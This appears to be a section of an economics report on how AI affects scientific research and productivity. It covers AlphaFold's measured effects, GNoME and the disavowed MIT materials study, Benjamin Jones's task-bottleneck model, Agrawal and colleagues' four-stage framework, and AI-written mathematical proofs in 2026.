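### From a discovery to higher productivity

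Jones and Summers also collected evidence on how long research takes to affect production. Companies usually bring a product to market within a few years of the research behind it. A 1971 study found a median of three years, and only 5% of firms in a 1982 survey reported more than five. Sales then take time to build up, so Jones and Summers allow three to six years in total. Academic research takes longer to have an effect. A 1990 study found that it took about 20 years to raise productivity in the relevant industries, although when patents cite scientific papers directly, the average lag is only six years.

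Most US research spending goes to developing products, not to basic science. Jones and Summers assume a delay of three years for development (63% of spending), six for applied research (20%) and twenty for basic research (17%), which gives an average delay of 6.5 years.

That period may be too short for spillovers. The studies of companies measure how soon a firm sells its own product, and other firms need more time to learn from it. The effect Fieldhouse and Mertens found became clear only 8 to 15 years after a change in funding, though this delay includes the time agencies take to spend the money.

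Their later work suggests spillovers can still matter within a decade. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $45 billion in additional research budgets for three federal agencies, most of it over five years. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that full funding would have raised TFP by 0.19% by 2028, more than a quarter of the gain Acemoglu expects from AI in ten years. The timing is optimistic because they assume research raises productivity as soon as it enters the government's R&D stock. Congress also soon provided less money than the Act had authorised.

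The next table applies the same reasoning to the 30% cut in research costs. It shows how much higher TFP would be after ten years if AI made the whole cut on the first day and research spending stayed at 3% of GDP. As in the earlier examples, research effort would otherwise grow 3% a year, and ideas get harder to find just fast enough to keep research's contribution to growth constant.

| Research's usual contribution to TFP growth | No delay | 3-year delay | 6.5-year delay | 10-year delay |
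|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points a year | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.4 points a year | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1.0 point a year | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0% |

With a contribution of 0.4 points and a delay of 6.5 years, the gain is 0.6%, about as large as Acemoglu's entire estimate. This is less than the 0.9% the country would get by doing the same research as before and spending the savings elsewhere, because the spillovers have hardly begun. In the long run, the additional research would raise TFP by 4.9%. For spillovers to matter within ten years, research costs have to fall early, funders have to spend the savings on more research, and the results have to reach production quickly. If AI took five years to lower costs and the results took another 6.5, the ten-year gain from additional research would be zero.

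Medicine is among the slowest cases. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that designing a single drug takes ten years on average and costs billions of dollars. He hopes AI can cut the time to months or even weeks. Clinical trials would still take time. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work very well. A drug begun in 2027 would reach patients in 2028 on his schedule. If it took ten years, it would arrive in 2037, after Acemoglu's forecast ends.

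## 2021 to 2026: What AlphaFold and materials-discovery tools changed

Hassabis's hopes for faster drug design draw on AlphaFold, his company's system for predicting protein structures. In July 2021 it made those predictions almost free, so economists can now study what happened to the research tasks around them. They have less evidence about AI tools that search for new materials, and the best-known study of those tools turned out to be unreliable.

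### The task that AlphaFold made cheap

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. To find the shape, they have traditionally had to purify the protein and examine it with X-rays or an electron microscope, which takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Laboratories have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, while databases hold the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

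AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the protein with related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network trained on about 170,000 experimental structures combines these clues into a full structure and gives a confidence score for each amino acid. In a blind competition in 2020, its average score was nearly 90, and the judges had long treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Winning entries had rarely scored above 40 before 2018. DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later, all free to use.

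AlphaFold's value depends on what researchers can do with its predictions. Solving 200 million structures at $100,000 each would have cost $20 trillion, but that is not a sensible estimate of AlphaFold's value because nobody would have paid to solve most of these proteins.

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions with experimental data and found that many matched remarkably well, but about 10% of the positions with very high confidence were wrong by a meaningful distance. AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a particular molecule is attached. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts proteins together with DNA, small molecules and other partners (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). AlphaFold 3 came too late to have much effect on the studies below,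 whose data mostly end in 2024.

### Structural biologists kept doing experiments

Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that laboratories solved and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. Quarterly deposits did not fall after AlphaFold's release, though they should have if its predictions were good substitutes for experiments. Leading journals also kept publishing the results. Researchers had collected the data for most of the latest deposits after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects.

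AlphaFold changed how researchers work out protein structures from X-ray data. They have to reconstruct a protein's shape from the pattern the X-rays produce, which is much easier if they can start from a similar structure. Before 2021, that meant using a similar protein that had already been solved. Among proteins with no known relative, the share that researchers solved with such a starting structure rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the starting structures that researchers reported for proteins without a close relative.

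This is task complementarity in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, because the machine made people more productive at a task they still did themselves. It also displaced little work, since nobody had been about to solve the structures of most proteins in the database. In Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*, Hill made the related point that making a task very easy lets people take on new tasks they could not do before.

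Structural biologists may be continuing some experiments out of habit. They have spent years learning the methods, and Hill and Stein note that they may keep using them after the results are no longer worth the cost. But many also distrust the predictions. In a later version of their study, Hill and Stein report that only 6% of the structural biologists surveyed would trust a prediction enough to skip the experiment always or most of the time. The study is quoted in *What Was AlphaFold?* by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a critic of AI companies.

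In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) found a larger response. They followed about 530,000 proteins and compared those that AlphaFold predicts confidently with those it predicts poorly, adjusting for how much biologists already knew about each. For a protein that AlphaFold covers fully, structure deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of new proteins did not increase. Researchers deposited more structures of familiar proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer structures from unexplored protein families.

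Hill and Stein's flat total is compatible with a 41% rise for well-predicted proteins if laboratories shifted effort to them from poorly predicted ones. But that shift should have raised the average confidence score of the proteins laboratories solved, and Hill and Stein found that the score fell slightly, by about one point. They also excluded many near-identical deposits, such as one protein with a series of different molecules attached, and these could include some of the follow-up work that Mohnen and Gans count. The exclusion probably does not explain the difference, however, because the total looked similar when Hill and Stein included those deposits.

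Jerry Qian's 2026 study, as Hill and Stein summarise it, found the opposite pattern to Mohnen and Gans. Qian found that, within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from the proteins AlphaFold predicts best, especially where there was little demand for the structure. The three studies disagree about which proteins attracted more experiments, but none suggests that AlphaFold made experiments unnecessary.

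Laboratories that competed with AlphaFold had to adjust more directly. In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli studied academic groups that took part in the prediction competition in 2018, when the first AlphaFold did unexpectedly well. Groups led by specialists grew and hired more computer scientists, even though AI had largely taken over their task, while groups led by generalists shrank.

### More basic biology, but no clear change in drug research

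Most researchers who use protein structures don't determine those structures themselves. One group had spent years trying to understand how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. It knew of an essential protein on the egg, but not how that protein recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, helped the group guess that the egg protein recognises a complex of three sperm proteins. The group confirmed the idea with experiments and published it in 2024.

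To find out how common such cases are, Hill and Stein used a database in which expert curators link papers to the proteins they are about. It covers about 547,000 proteins, of which 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The prediction added little for those 8%, so they serve as the comparison group for the other 92%, which gained a predicted structure. Hill and Stein left out papers that report new structures and compared how research on the two groups changed after 2021. The ranges in this table come from their standard errors.

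| Research on newly covered proteins | Change relative to comparison group | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +16% | +14% to +19% |
| Papers divided among the proteins they cover | +22% | +19% to +26% |
| Papers about a single protein | +25% | +21% to +30% |
| Early drug tests | +2% | −22% to +34% |

The effect on papers grew to between 35% and 40% by 2024. AlphaFold is the likely cause, since papers on the newly covered proteins cited it about 50% more often than papers on other proteins.

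These figures show that research shifted toward the newly covered proteins, but not necessarily that total research grew. The number of recorded papers fell in both groups after 2021, probably because curators take time to add them, but it fell less for the newly covered proteins. Those proteins had received a little under half of all protein research before AlphaFold, so a 22% rise would mean about 10% more protein research overall if none of the additional papers replaced work on other proteins. If biologists only switched from one protein to another, the total would not have changed.

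Mohnen and Gans worry that AI could narrow science, because the experiments it encourages now cover fewer unexplored protein families and will supply the training data for later systems. Hill and Stein describe AlphaFold as a floodlight that drew attention to neglected proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also argue that AI can widen research. Both can happen at once, since biologists may use predictions to study unfamiliar proteins while structural biologists run more detailed experiments on familiar ones. Even then, the risk to future training data would remain, because those data come from the experiments.

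Hill and Stein found no significant change in the number of published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug. This doesn't rule out an effect on early drug research, because the range of their estimate includes an increase as large as the one in basic research, and companies keep many of their tests private.

Other measures nevertheless support the same conclusion. According to *What Was AlphaFold?*, the later version of Hill and Stein's study found no statistically significant rise in relevant medical patents between 2019 and 2025. Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy, analysed 5 million papers, patents and other records in a commissioned study. It reports in *AI and science are colliding* that work building on AlphaFold had benefits for patents and clinical research, but that other leading structural biology methods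 often had a similar effect.

Biologists still had promising proteins to study. A US government programme estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein think the more likely obstacle is that scientists cannot tell from a structure whether a protein causes a disease. Researchers have to establish that by switching genes off in cells and animals before a company will spend money on finding a drug. For comparison, the later version of Hill and Stein's study found that discovering a link between a gene and a disease more than doubles patent applications within four to five years, according to *What Was AlphaFold?*.

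Even when the disease is well understood, a structure is only an early step in developing a drug. Researchers published the structure of an HIV enzyme in 1989, when they had already shown that the virus needed it to reproduce. In 1995, regulators approved the first drug to block that enzyme. This took six years instead of the usual 10 to 15 because regulators had sped up their reviews in response to the AIDS epidemic.

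### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Drug companies also use AI tools other than AlphaFold. Several have built systems to choose which proteins to target or to design molecules, and some of the resulting drugs have entered clinical trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, collected the results up to the end of 2023. In Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 drugs (88%) succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works in patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

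With only ten drugs, the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But it makes sense that AI would help more in Phase I than in Phase II. AI can help chemists design a molecule that the body absorbs well and avoids harmful side effects, qualities that matter most in Phase I. Phase II trials often fail because blocking the chosen protein does not help with the disease, a problem that a better molecule cannot fix.

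Jayatunga and colleagues calculate that, if these rates persist, the chance of a drug passing all its trials would rise from 5–10% to about 9–18%. The same number of trials would then produce nearly twice as many drugs, though each trial would take just as long.

Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, is one example of how long drug development with AI can take. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months. It began testing the drug in people in late 2021 and published the results of a Phase II trial with 71 patients in June 2025. Patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the company still needs a much larger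 trial.

At the end of 2025, Takeda announced that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had succeeded in two Phase III trials. The drug's designers used software from the company Schrödinger that relies heavily on simulating physics, so whether AI designed it depends on what counts as AI design. Regulators had not approved any AI-designed drug by then.

### GNoME and the search for new crystals

In materials science, the gap between a prediction and a useful product is even wider. In November 2023, DeepMind published GNoME, a system that searches for new inorganic crystals of the kind used in batteries and computer chips. A neural network estimates a candidate crystal's energy, which indicates whether it would be stable or break down into other compounds. Slower physics calculations then check the best candidates, and the network learns from the results. By the end, these calculations confirmed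 the stability of more than 80% of the candidates that GNoME had produced by modifying known crystals.

Merchant and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, used a model called GNoME to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. Scientists had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures without using GNoME's list. This supports the accuracy of the predictions but does not show that GNoME led to new materials.

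The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, offered a more direct test. Its team, which had used DeepMind's data to help choose targets, reported in the same month that robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions assumed that each type of atom sits in its own fixed position, but in many real crystals different atoms share positions at random. The A-Lab's software had misidentified these disordered crystals as new, ordered ones.

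Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, examined GNoME's list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known crystals, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements that would make them impractical. The disagreement is partly about the word "material", which DeepMind used for any stable crystal and the two chemists reserve for something with a use. The distinction matters for economic growth because a stable crystal has no economic value until somebody finds a way to make it and a purpose for it.

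GNoME may still prove useful as a list of candidates and as training data for better models. It had a harder starting point than AlphaFold, whose database contains proteins that exist in nature and that many biologists already had questions about. Most of GNoME's crystals have never existed, and researchers were not already trying to determine their structures.

### The study that MIT disavowed

For several months, a study of an industrial laboratory appeared to show that such tools did lead to new products. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He claimed that a large US company had given an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more product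 prototypes.

The paper seemed to supply the evidence that economists lacked, and it attracted wide press coverage. Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor championed it. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked them how the technology worked and which laboratory could have seen such gains. They could not resolve the questions and took them to MIT, which conducted a confidential review.

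On 16 May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public circulation and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. It did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy.

None of the figures in Toner-Rodgers's paper should count as evidence. That includes the less famous claims that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, that AI took over 57% of the work of generating ideas, and that 82% of scientists became less satisfied with their jobs. Some of these claims may still be true of real laboratories.

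The most important claim lost is that a gain in discovery led to more patents and, to a lesser extent, more products. No other prominent study had claimed to trace the effects of an AI research tool that far. The AlphaFold studies now come closest. In them, eliminating almost all the work of one task made some experiments easier and drew more basic research to neglected proteins within three years, but any effect on the search for drugs was too small or too slow to detect.

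## 2025 to 2026: Models of how far AI can speed up research when some tasks stay slow

AlphaFold made one research task almost free, yet studies have found no clear change in drug discovery. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models why such a large gain can have so small an effect, and what AI would have to do to have a larger one. He had worked with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones on the 2017 model in which machines do some research tasks and people do the rest. In his 2025 model, he leaves out the wider economy and examines how much progress a laboratory can make on a fixed budget.

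### Task share, cost advantage and bottlenecks

How far AI can speed up research depends on three quantities. One is γ, the share of research tasks that machines can do, where "machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.

C is the average cost advantage of machines over people across all the tasks that machines do. If an AI system solves 100 problems for $10 and a mathematician solves the same 100 for $1,000, the machine's advantage at that task is 100. C rises when machines get better or cheaper, or when researchers' wages go up. A laboratory uses a machine only where the advantage is at least one, so C is never below one.

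θ describes how far slow tasks hold back the rest. If θ were 1, progress would be the ordinary average of the work done on each task, and strength in one task would fully make up for weakness in another. The lower θ is, the more the weak tasks count. At −1 progress is the harmonic mean, and at minus infinity the slowest task alone determines it. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−θ), so a θ of −1 is the elasticity of one half from the earlier examples.

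Jones works out how the laboratory should divide its budget to make the most progress. Compared with spending the same money on people alone, the result is

progress per dollar = [ γ·C^(−b) + 1 − γ ]^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ−1)

His full equation also includes the size of the budget and the difficulty of finding new ideas, but these cancel out in the comparison. With θ at −1, b is one half, and the formula becomes

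progress per dollar = 1 / ( γ/√C + 1 − γ )²

Suppose machines can do half the tasks. If they cost as much as people for the same work, C is one and the laboratory gains nothing, which makes them the research equivalent of Acemoglu and Restrepo's so-so machines. A tenfold cost advantage gives 2.3 times the progress, a hundredfold advantage gives 3.3 times, and free machines give 4 times, which is the limit. If machines can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to 100 times. Aghion and colleagues' model has the same limits.

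In an April 2026 talk, published as the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones said that making half the tasks infinitely fast would speed up research by at most a factor of 2, because the harmonic mean of one and infinity is two. As in the earlier two-task example, this assumes that no budget moves to the slow tasks. If the half of the budget that the machine tasks no longer need goes to the slow tasks, the gain doubles to a factor of 4.

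The second doubling requires the laboratory to hire more experimenters at the same wage. Jones takes wages as given, which is reasonable for one laboratory. If every laboratory in a field wanted more experimenters at once, much of the money might only raise their pay. The gain would then stay closer to 2, unless researchers from the automated tasks could retrain as experimenters.

### Better machines or wider automation

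When machines have a tenfold advantage at half the tasks, research progresses 2.3 times as fast. Making the machines free raises this to 4 times, while extending them to 90% of the tasks at the same tenfold advantage raises it to 6.8 times. Once machines are good at some tasks, extending them to more tasks therefore speeds up research more than improving them at the tasks they already do.

With θ at −1 and half the tasks automated, the break-even point between improving the machines and extending them to the remaining tasks is a fourfold advantage. Machines that good would give 4 times the progress if they did every task, and machines limited to half the tasks could never give more than that, however much they improved. If their advantage is smaller, improving them has more potential than extending them.

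The lesson also depends on θ, as these multiples of progress per dollar show:

| θ | Half the tasks, C = 10 | Half the tasks, C = 100 | Half the tasks, free machines | 90% of tasks, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 7.9 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 7.2 |
| −1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 | 6.8 |
| −2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Minus infinity | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 5.3 |

When θ is −1 or below, machines with a tenfold advantage at 90% of tasks add more than machines with an unlimited advantage at half of them. When θ is zero, no task is a strict bottleneck, and a hundredfold advantage at half the tasks is worth more than the wider automation. Because θ greatly affects the value of extremely good machines but hardly affects the value of wider automation, a forecast that relies on superintelligence in a narrow set of tasks needs a good estimate of θ.

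*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the same two effects in a model of AI research. Better technology gets more research out of each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and it leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

### What a tenfold acceleration would take

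To apply the model to current research, Jones uses US and OECD data in which wages make up about two-thirds of research spending. He assumes that machines do half the tasks and that θ is −1. Together, these figures imply that machines have a fourfold advantage, which is exactly the break-even point. Making all current machines infinitely productive would multiply the rate of progress by 2.25, and so would extending them to every task at their current quality. Doing both for 90% of the tasks that people now do would multiply it by 225.

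The figure of 2.25 is too high for AI alone, because much of the other third of spending pays for buildings, materials and equipment such as particle accelerators. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite productivity at those tasks would raise the rate of progress by 44%.

Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, roughly what Amodei predicts for biology. With the same starting assumptions, AI would have to take over a little more than half of researchers' current tasks to do this, however intelligent it was. Machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive as today if AI took over 60% of the tasks, or about 10 times as productive if it took over 80%. In this calculation, Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could not deliver a tenfold acceleration if more than half of people's research tasks had to happen outside a computer.

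Smaller accelerations could still matter a great deal. Jones points out that raising growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. But the growth rate would have to stay higher. With β at 3, a one-time 44% improvement in research productivity would eventually leave technology only 13% above its old path.

### Evidence on the strength of bottlenecks

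The main direct evidence for a θ of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It appeared to be negative in all of them and was about −1 in the median field. The estimate relies on differences between the people who worked on projects, so it does not automatically apply to AI. A weak co-author may hold back a strong one more or less than a slow experiment holds back fast data analysis.

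Jones also argues from past research tools. Inverting the matrix for a large regression, a standard statistical calculation, would take him a lifetime by hand, and a computer does it in a minute. Economics has not advanced nearly that fast, so other tasks must be holding it back. This evidence is suggestive but does not determine θ, because the result also depends on how much of research consists of running regressions. If regressions made up 5% of research, a millionfold improvement would only double the rate of progress even with θ at zero. Jones acknowledged in his talk at the San Francisco Fed that progress in economics is hard to measure.

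New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observes that computers radically improved some important tasks in particle physics while people still did a large share of the rest. The same thing happened when structural biologists began using AlphaFold's predictions as starting points for experiments. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, new tasks offset some of the automation, so γ may rise more slowly than we would expect from a list of today's tasks.

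Economists have tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between the two main inputs to AI research, people's work and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If laboratories respond by using much more computing power per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. A direct comparison gave an elasticity of 2.58, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.6 and means there is hardly any bottleneck.

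However, larger AI models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero. At that elasticity, more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate may be badly wrong. Their only figure for research computing was for OpenAI in 2024, when it was a third of the computing used to train models. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments is constant. Their results are compatible with almost any view of bottlenecks in AI research.

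Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself without more computing power or staff. They roughly calculate that this would require each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. That figure has been rising, so bottlenecks have not yet stopped better models from becoming more useful in research, but they could if people, data or computing power for experiments became scarce.

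γ is easier to measure than θ. Jones recommends splitting a real project into tasks and comparing what people and AI can do on each, as in PaperBench, a 2025 test based on replicating 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers divided the work into 8,316 tasks, and Jones takes the best AI system's result to mean that it could do 21% of them. With θ at −1, free machines limited to 21% of the tasks would speed up progress by at most 1.6 times. AI has improved a great deal since then, and replicating a paper is only part of research. The method is more useful than an ordinary test score, which averages right and wrong answers as if θ were 1. An answer sheet that is 98% right earns a high mark, but a rocket with 2% of its parts missing does not fly.

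### The double bottleneck

Even if AI overcame the bottlenecks within one research field, its effect on the whole economy could still be modest. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back progress in each field and slow sectors hold back the economy.

Computers illustrate the second part. In his talk, Jones said that the number of calculations a dollar buys had grown by a factor of about 10^17 over fifty years, while TFP had roughly tripled. The tripling looks too high, since growth of 1% a year for fifty years raises TFP by only 64%. Computers became so cheap that people spend less on them than on restaurant meals, which cooks and waiters provide in much the same way as they did fifty years ago.

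Suppose AI raises technical progress from 1% to 4% a year in half of the economy, where research happens mostly on computers, and leaves it at 1% in the other half. Overall productivity growth rises to 2.5% at first. If the two halves' products are hard to substitute, with an elasticity of one half, spending gradually shifts towards the slow half. Growth falls to about 2% after fifty years and 1.6% after a hundred, even if ideas get no harder to find.

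The same applies to health. Curing one disease adds less to average lifespan than the disease's importance suggests, because people who survive it eventually die of another. AI would therefore have to speed up research in many fields to transform either incomes or lifespans. Jones sees some reason for optimism in services, which make up a large part of the economy and have been hard to improve. AI may improve them more than earlier machines did because much of the work is cognitive, such as making a diagnosis or drafting a contract.

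### Questions, ideas, designs and tests

Jones keeps people's productivity at their own tasks fixed in his main results. AI could raise it, and his equation implies that this would be very valuable. Once machine tasks are nearly free, doubling the speed at which people do the remaining tasks doubles the rate of progress. Agrawal and colleagues concentrate on this kind of help in their March 2026 chapter. They divide research into four stages and multiply the productivity of each:

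research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

For a team looking for a drug, "questions" is the chance that the team finds a problem worth working on in a given period, such as a malfunctioning protein that no known molecule can block. "Ideas" measures how well the team combines existing knowledge to decide what kind of molecule might work. "Designs" is the chance that a candidate molecule succeeds when tested, and "tests" is the number of tests each scientist can run in a given time.

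AI has helped most with designs, where there are far too many possibilities for people to search but plenty of data to train a model on. Agrawal and colleagues expect people to remain essential wherever data are scarce and the work needs judgement, by which they mean the ability to recognise what matters and why. Their examples include choosing a question, guessing at an explanation for a surprising result, and weighing a drug's effectiveness against its safety.

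They describe an experiment by Ludwig and Mullainathan in which people and AI shared the work of finding a hypothesis. An algorithm had learned that defendants' faces helped predict which of them judges would release before trial, a pattern people had missed, but nobody knew which features mattered. The algorithm then altered mug shots to make release more likely. People who compared the original and altered pictures noticed that the faces differed in how well groomed and how full they were, which gave researchers a hypothesis to test.

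Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI will not match human judgement across science for about ten years, though they don't rule it out eventually. Their own evidence shows that this assumption is risky. In early 2024, leading models scored no more than about 9% on a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. By the end of that year, one system scored 87.5%. On a harder set released in 2025, scores rose from low single digits to 54% by January 2026, close to the 60% that an individual person typically scores. Solving these puzzles is much simpler than choosing a research question, but it requires the kind of inference from scarce data that Agrawal and colleagues consider difficult for AI.

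Their formula also has much weaker bottlenecks than Jones's model. Because it multiplies the stages, a tenfold improvement in designs always makes research ten times as productive, even if testing is as slow as before. This makes sense up to a point, since a laboratory that tests better candidates wastes fewer tests. But the chance of success cannot exceed 100%, so if one candidate in 50 already works, better designs can raise productivity at most 50-fold, and any further gain requires faster tests.

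### Scientists' skill with AI

The chapter's other model adapts Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, in which people and machines compete for tasks. In the chapter's version, AI experts, who know both their field and how to use AI in it, compete with ordinary scientists, who have no training in AI. AI can help with some tasks but not others, and technical progress widens the range of tasks it can help with. AI experts take over tasks from ordinary scientists, but no task passes entirely to a machine.

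The benefit of better AI therefore depends on how many scientists can use it. Suppose AI makes experts three times as fast at any task where it is useful, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If AI's range grows from 20% to 40% of research tasks, research output rises by 21% when four in ten scientists are AI experts, but by only 1% when one in ten is. In the second case the experts are already busy, so ordinary scientists must do most of the tasks added to AI's range without AI. Training more experts would raise output and also reduce the pay gap between experts and ordinary scientists.

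Training people to use AI does not remove every shortage. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) includes a second version of its model in which everybody can use AI but people differ in their other skills. Better tools then change which tasks people choose, and total productivity suffers if too few people do an essential one. In materials science, for example, AI might draw researchers into designing new compounds and leave too few who can make them.

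### How far the model reconciles Acemoglu and Charles Jones

Agrawal and colleagues present their chapter as a way to accommodate both Acemoglu and Charles Jones. They quote Acemoglu's upper limits on gains over a whole decade as 0.55% for TFP and 0.90% for GDP, and contrast these with a 2024 paper in which Jones supposes that AI raises growth to "perhaps 10 percent per year". They point out that Jones used this number to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for such growth, not to make a forecast. This difference in purpose partly explains the gap between the two economists' figures.

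The chapter follows Charles Jones in holding that AI will affect growth most through the production of ideas. It also adopts Acemoglu's points that human judgement will still be needed, and that a new technology requires training and reorganisation before it brings benefits. These views are compatible in economic theory, because the task model does not require AI's effect on growth to be small.

The chapter does not settle which effect to expect. To keep the model simple, Agrawal and colleagues put the four-stage formula into Romer's version of the idea production function. A single doubling of productivity in any stage therefore doubles the growth rate permanently, rather than producing the 26% level effect that a β of 3 implies. The model of AI skills is separate from the four stages, so the chapter cannot show how much a shortage of experts would slow growth.

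The chapter's models also contain no dates, so they cannot be used to test Acemoglu's judgement about timing. That would require estimates of how quickly AI improves each stage, how quickly scientists learn to use it, and how long the results take to reach production. Agrawal and colleagues propose to start by following research teams before and after they adopt AI and measuring the change in productivity at each stage.

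## 2026: What language models have done to researchers' work and output

Acemoglu left science out of his 2024 forecast partly because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years, but in mathematics they came in less than three. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries that is like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computers can calculate a determinant quickly, but the proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows too fast with the size of the matrix. In the same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

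In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes another result from that week. Three researchers published a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that its main ideas came entirely from AI, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

### Why famous proofs may not raise GDP soon

Acemoglu's expectation was wrong about what AI could do in mathematics, but his account of which tasks suit AI has held up better. He argued that AI learns best where success is easy to measure, and software can check a formal proof line by line. Nobody can check a new drug or a theory of inflation that way, so the proofs are weaker evidence about the rest of science. They also provide little evidence about productivity in 2034, the subject of his forecast.

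VP ≠ VNP establishes an impossibility result that most researchers already believed, so no firm had been planning around the opposite answer. Mathematicians had likewise been proving theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof mostly confirms results they already used.

A third advance, in linear programming, is closer to practice. Airlines and refineries use this mathematics to plan schedules and production. Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released an AI-written algorithm whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. This solves one of the field's two big open problems. But existing software already handles most practical cases quickly, and an airline gains only if the new method is faster on its own schedules. If these AI systems affect GDP, it will probably be because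 engineers and laboratories use them on problems that firms already pay to solve.

In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) writes that academics who try language models in their own work often find the results less dramatic than the headlines suggest. He made more progress once he let Claude, Anthropic's model, look for problems that suited it. This led to a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of those uses were correct but unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

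### What scientists use AI for

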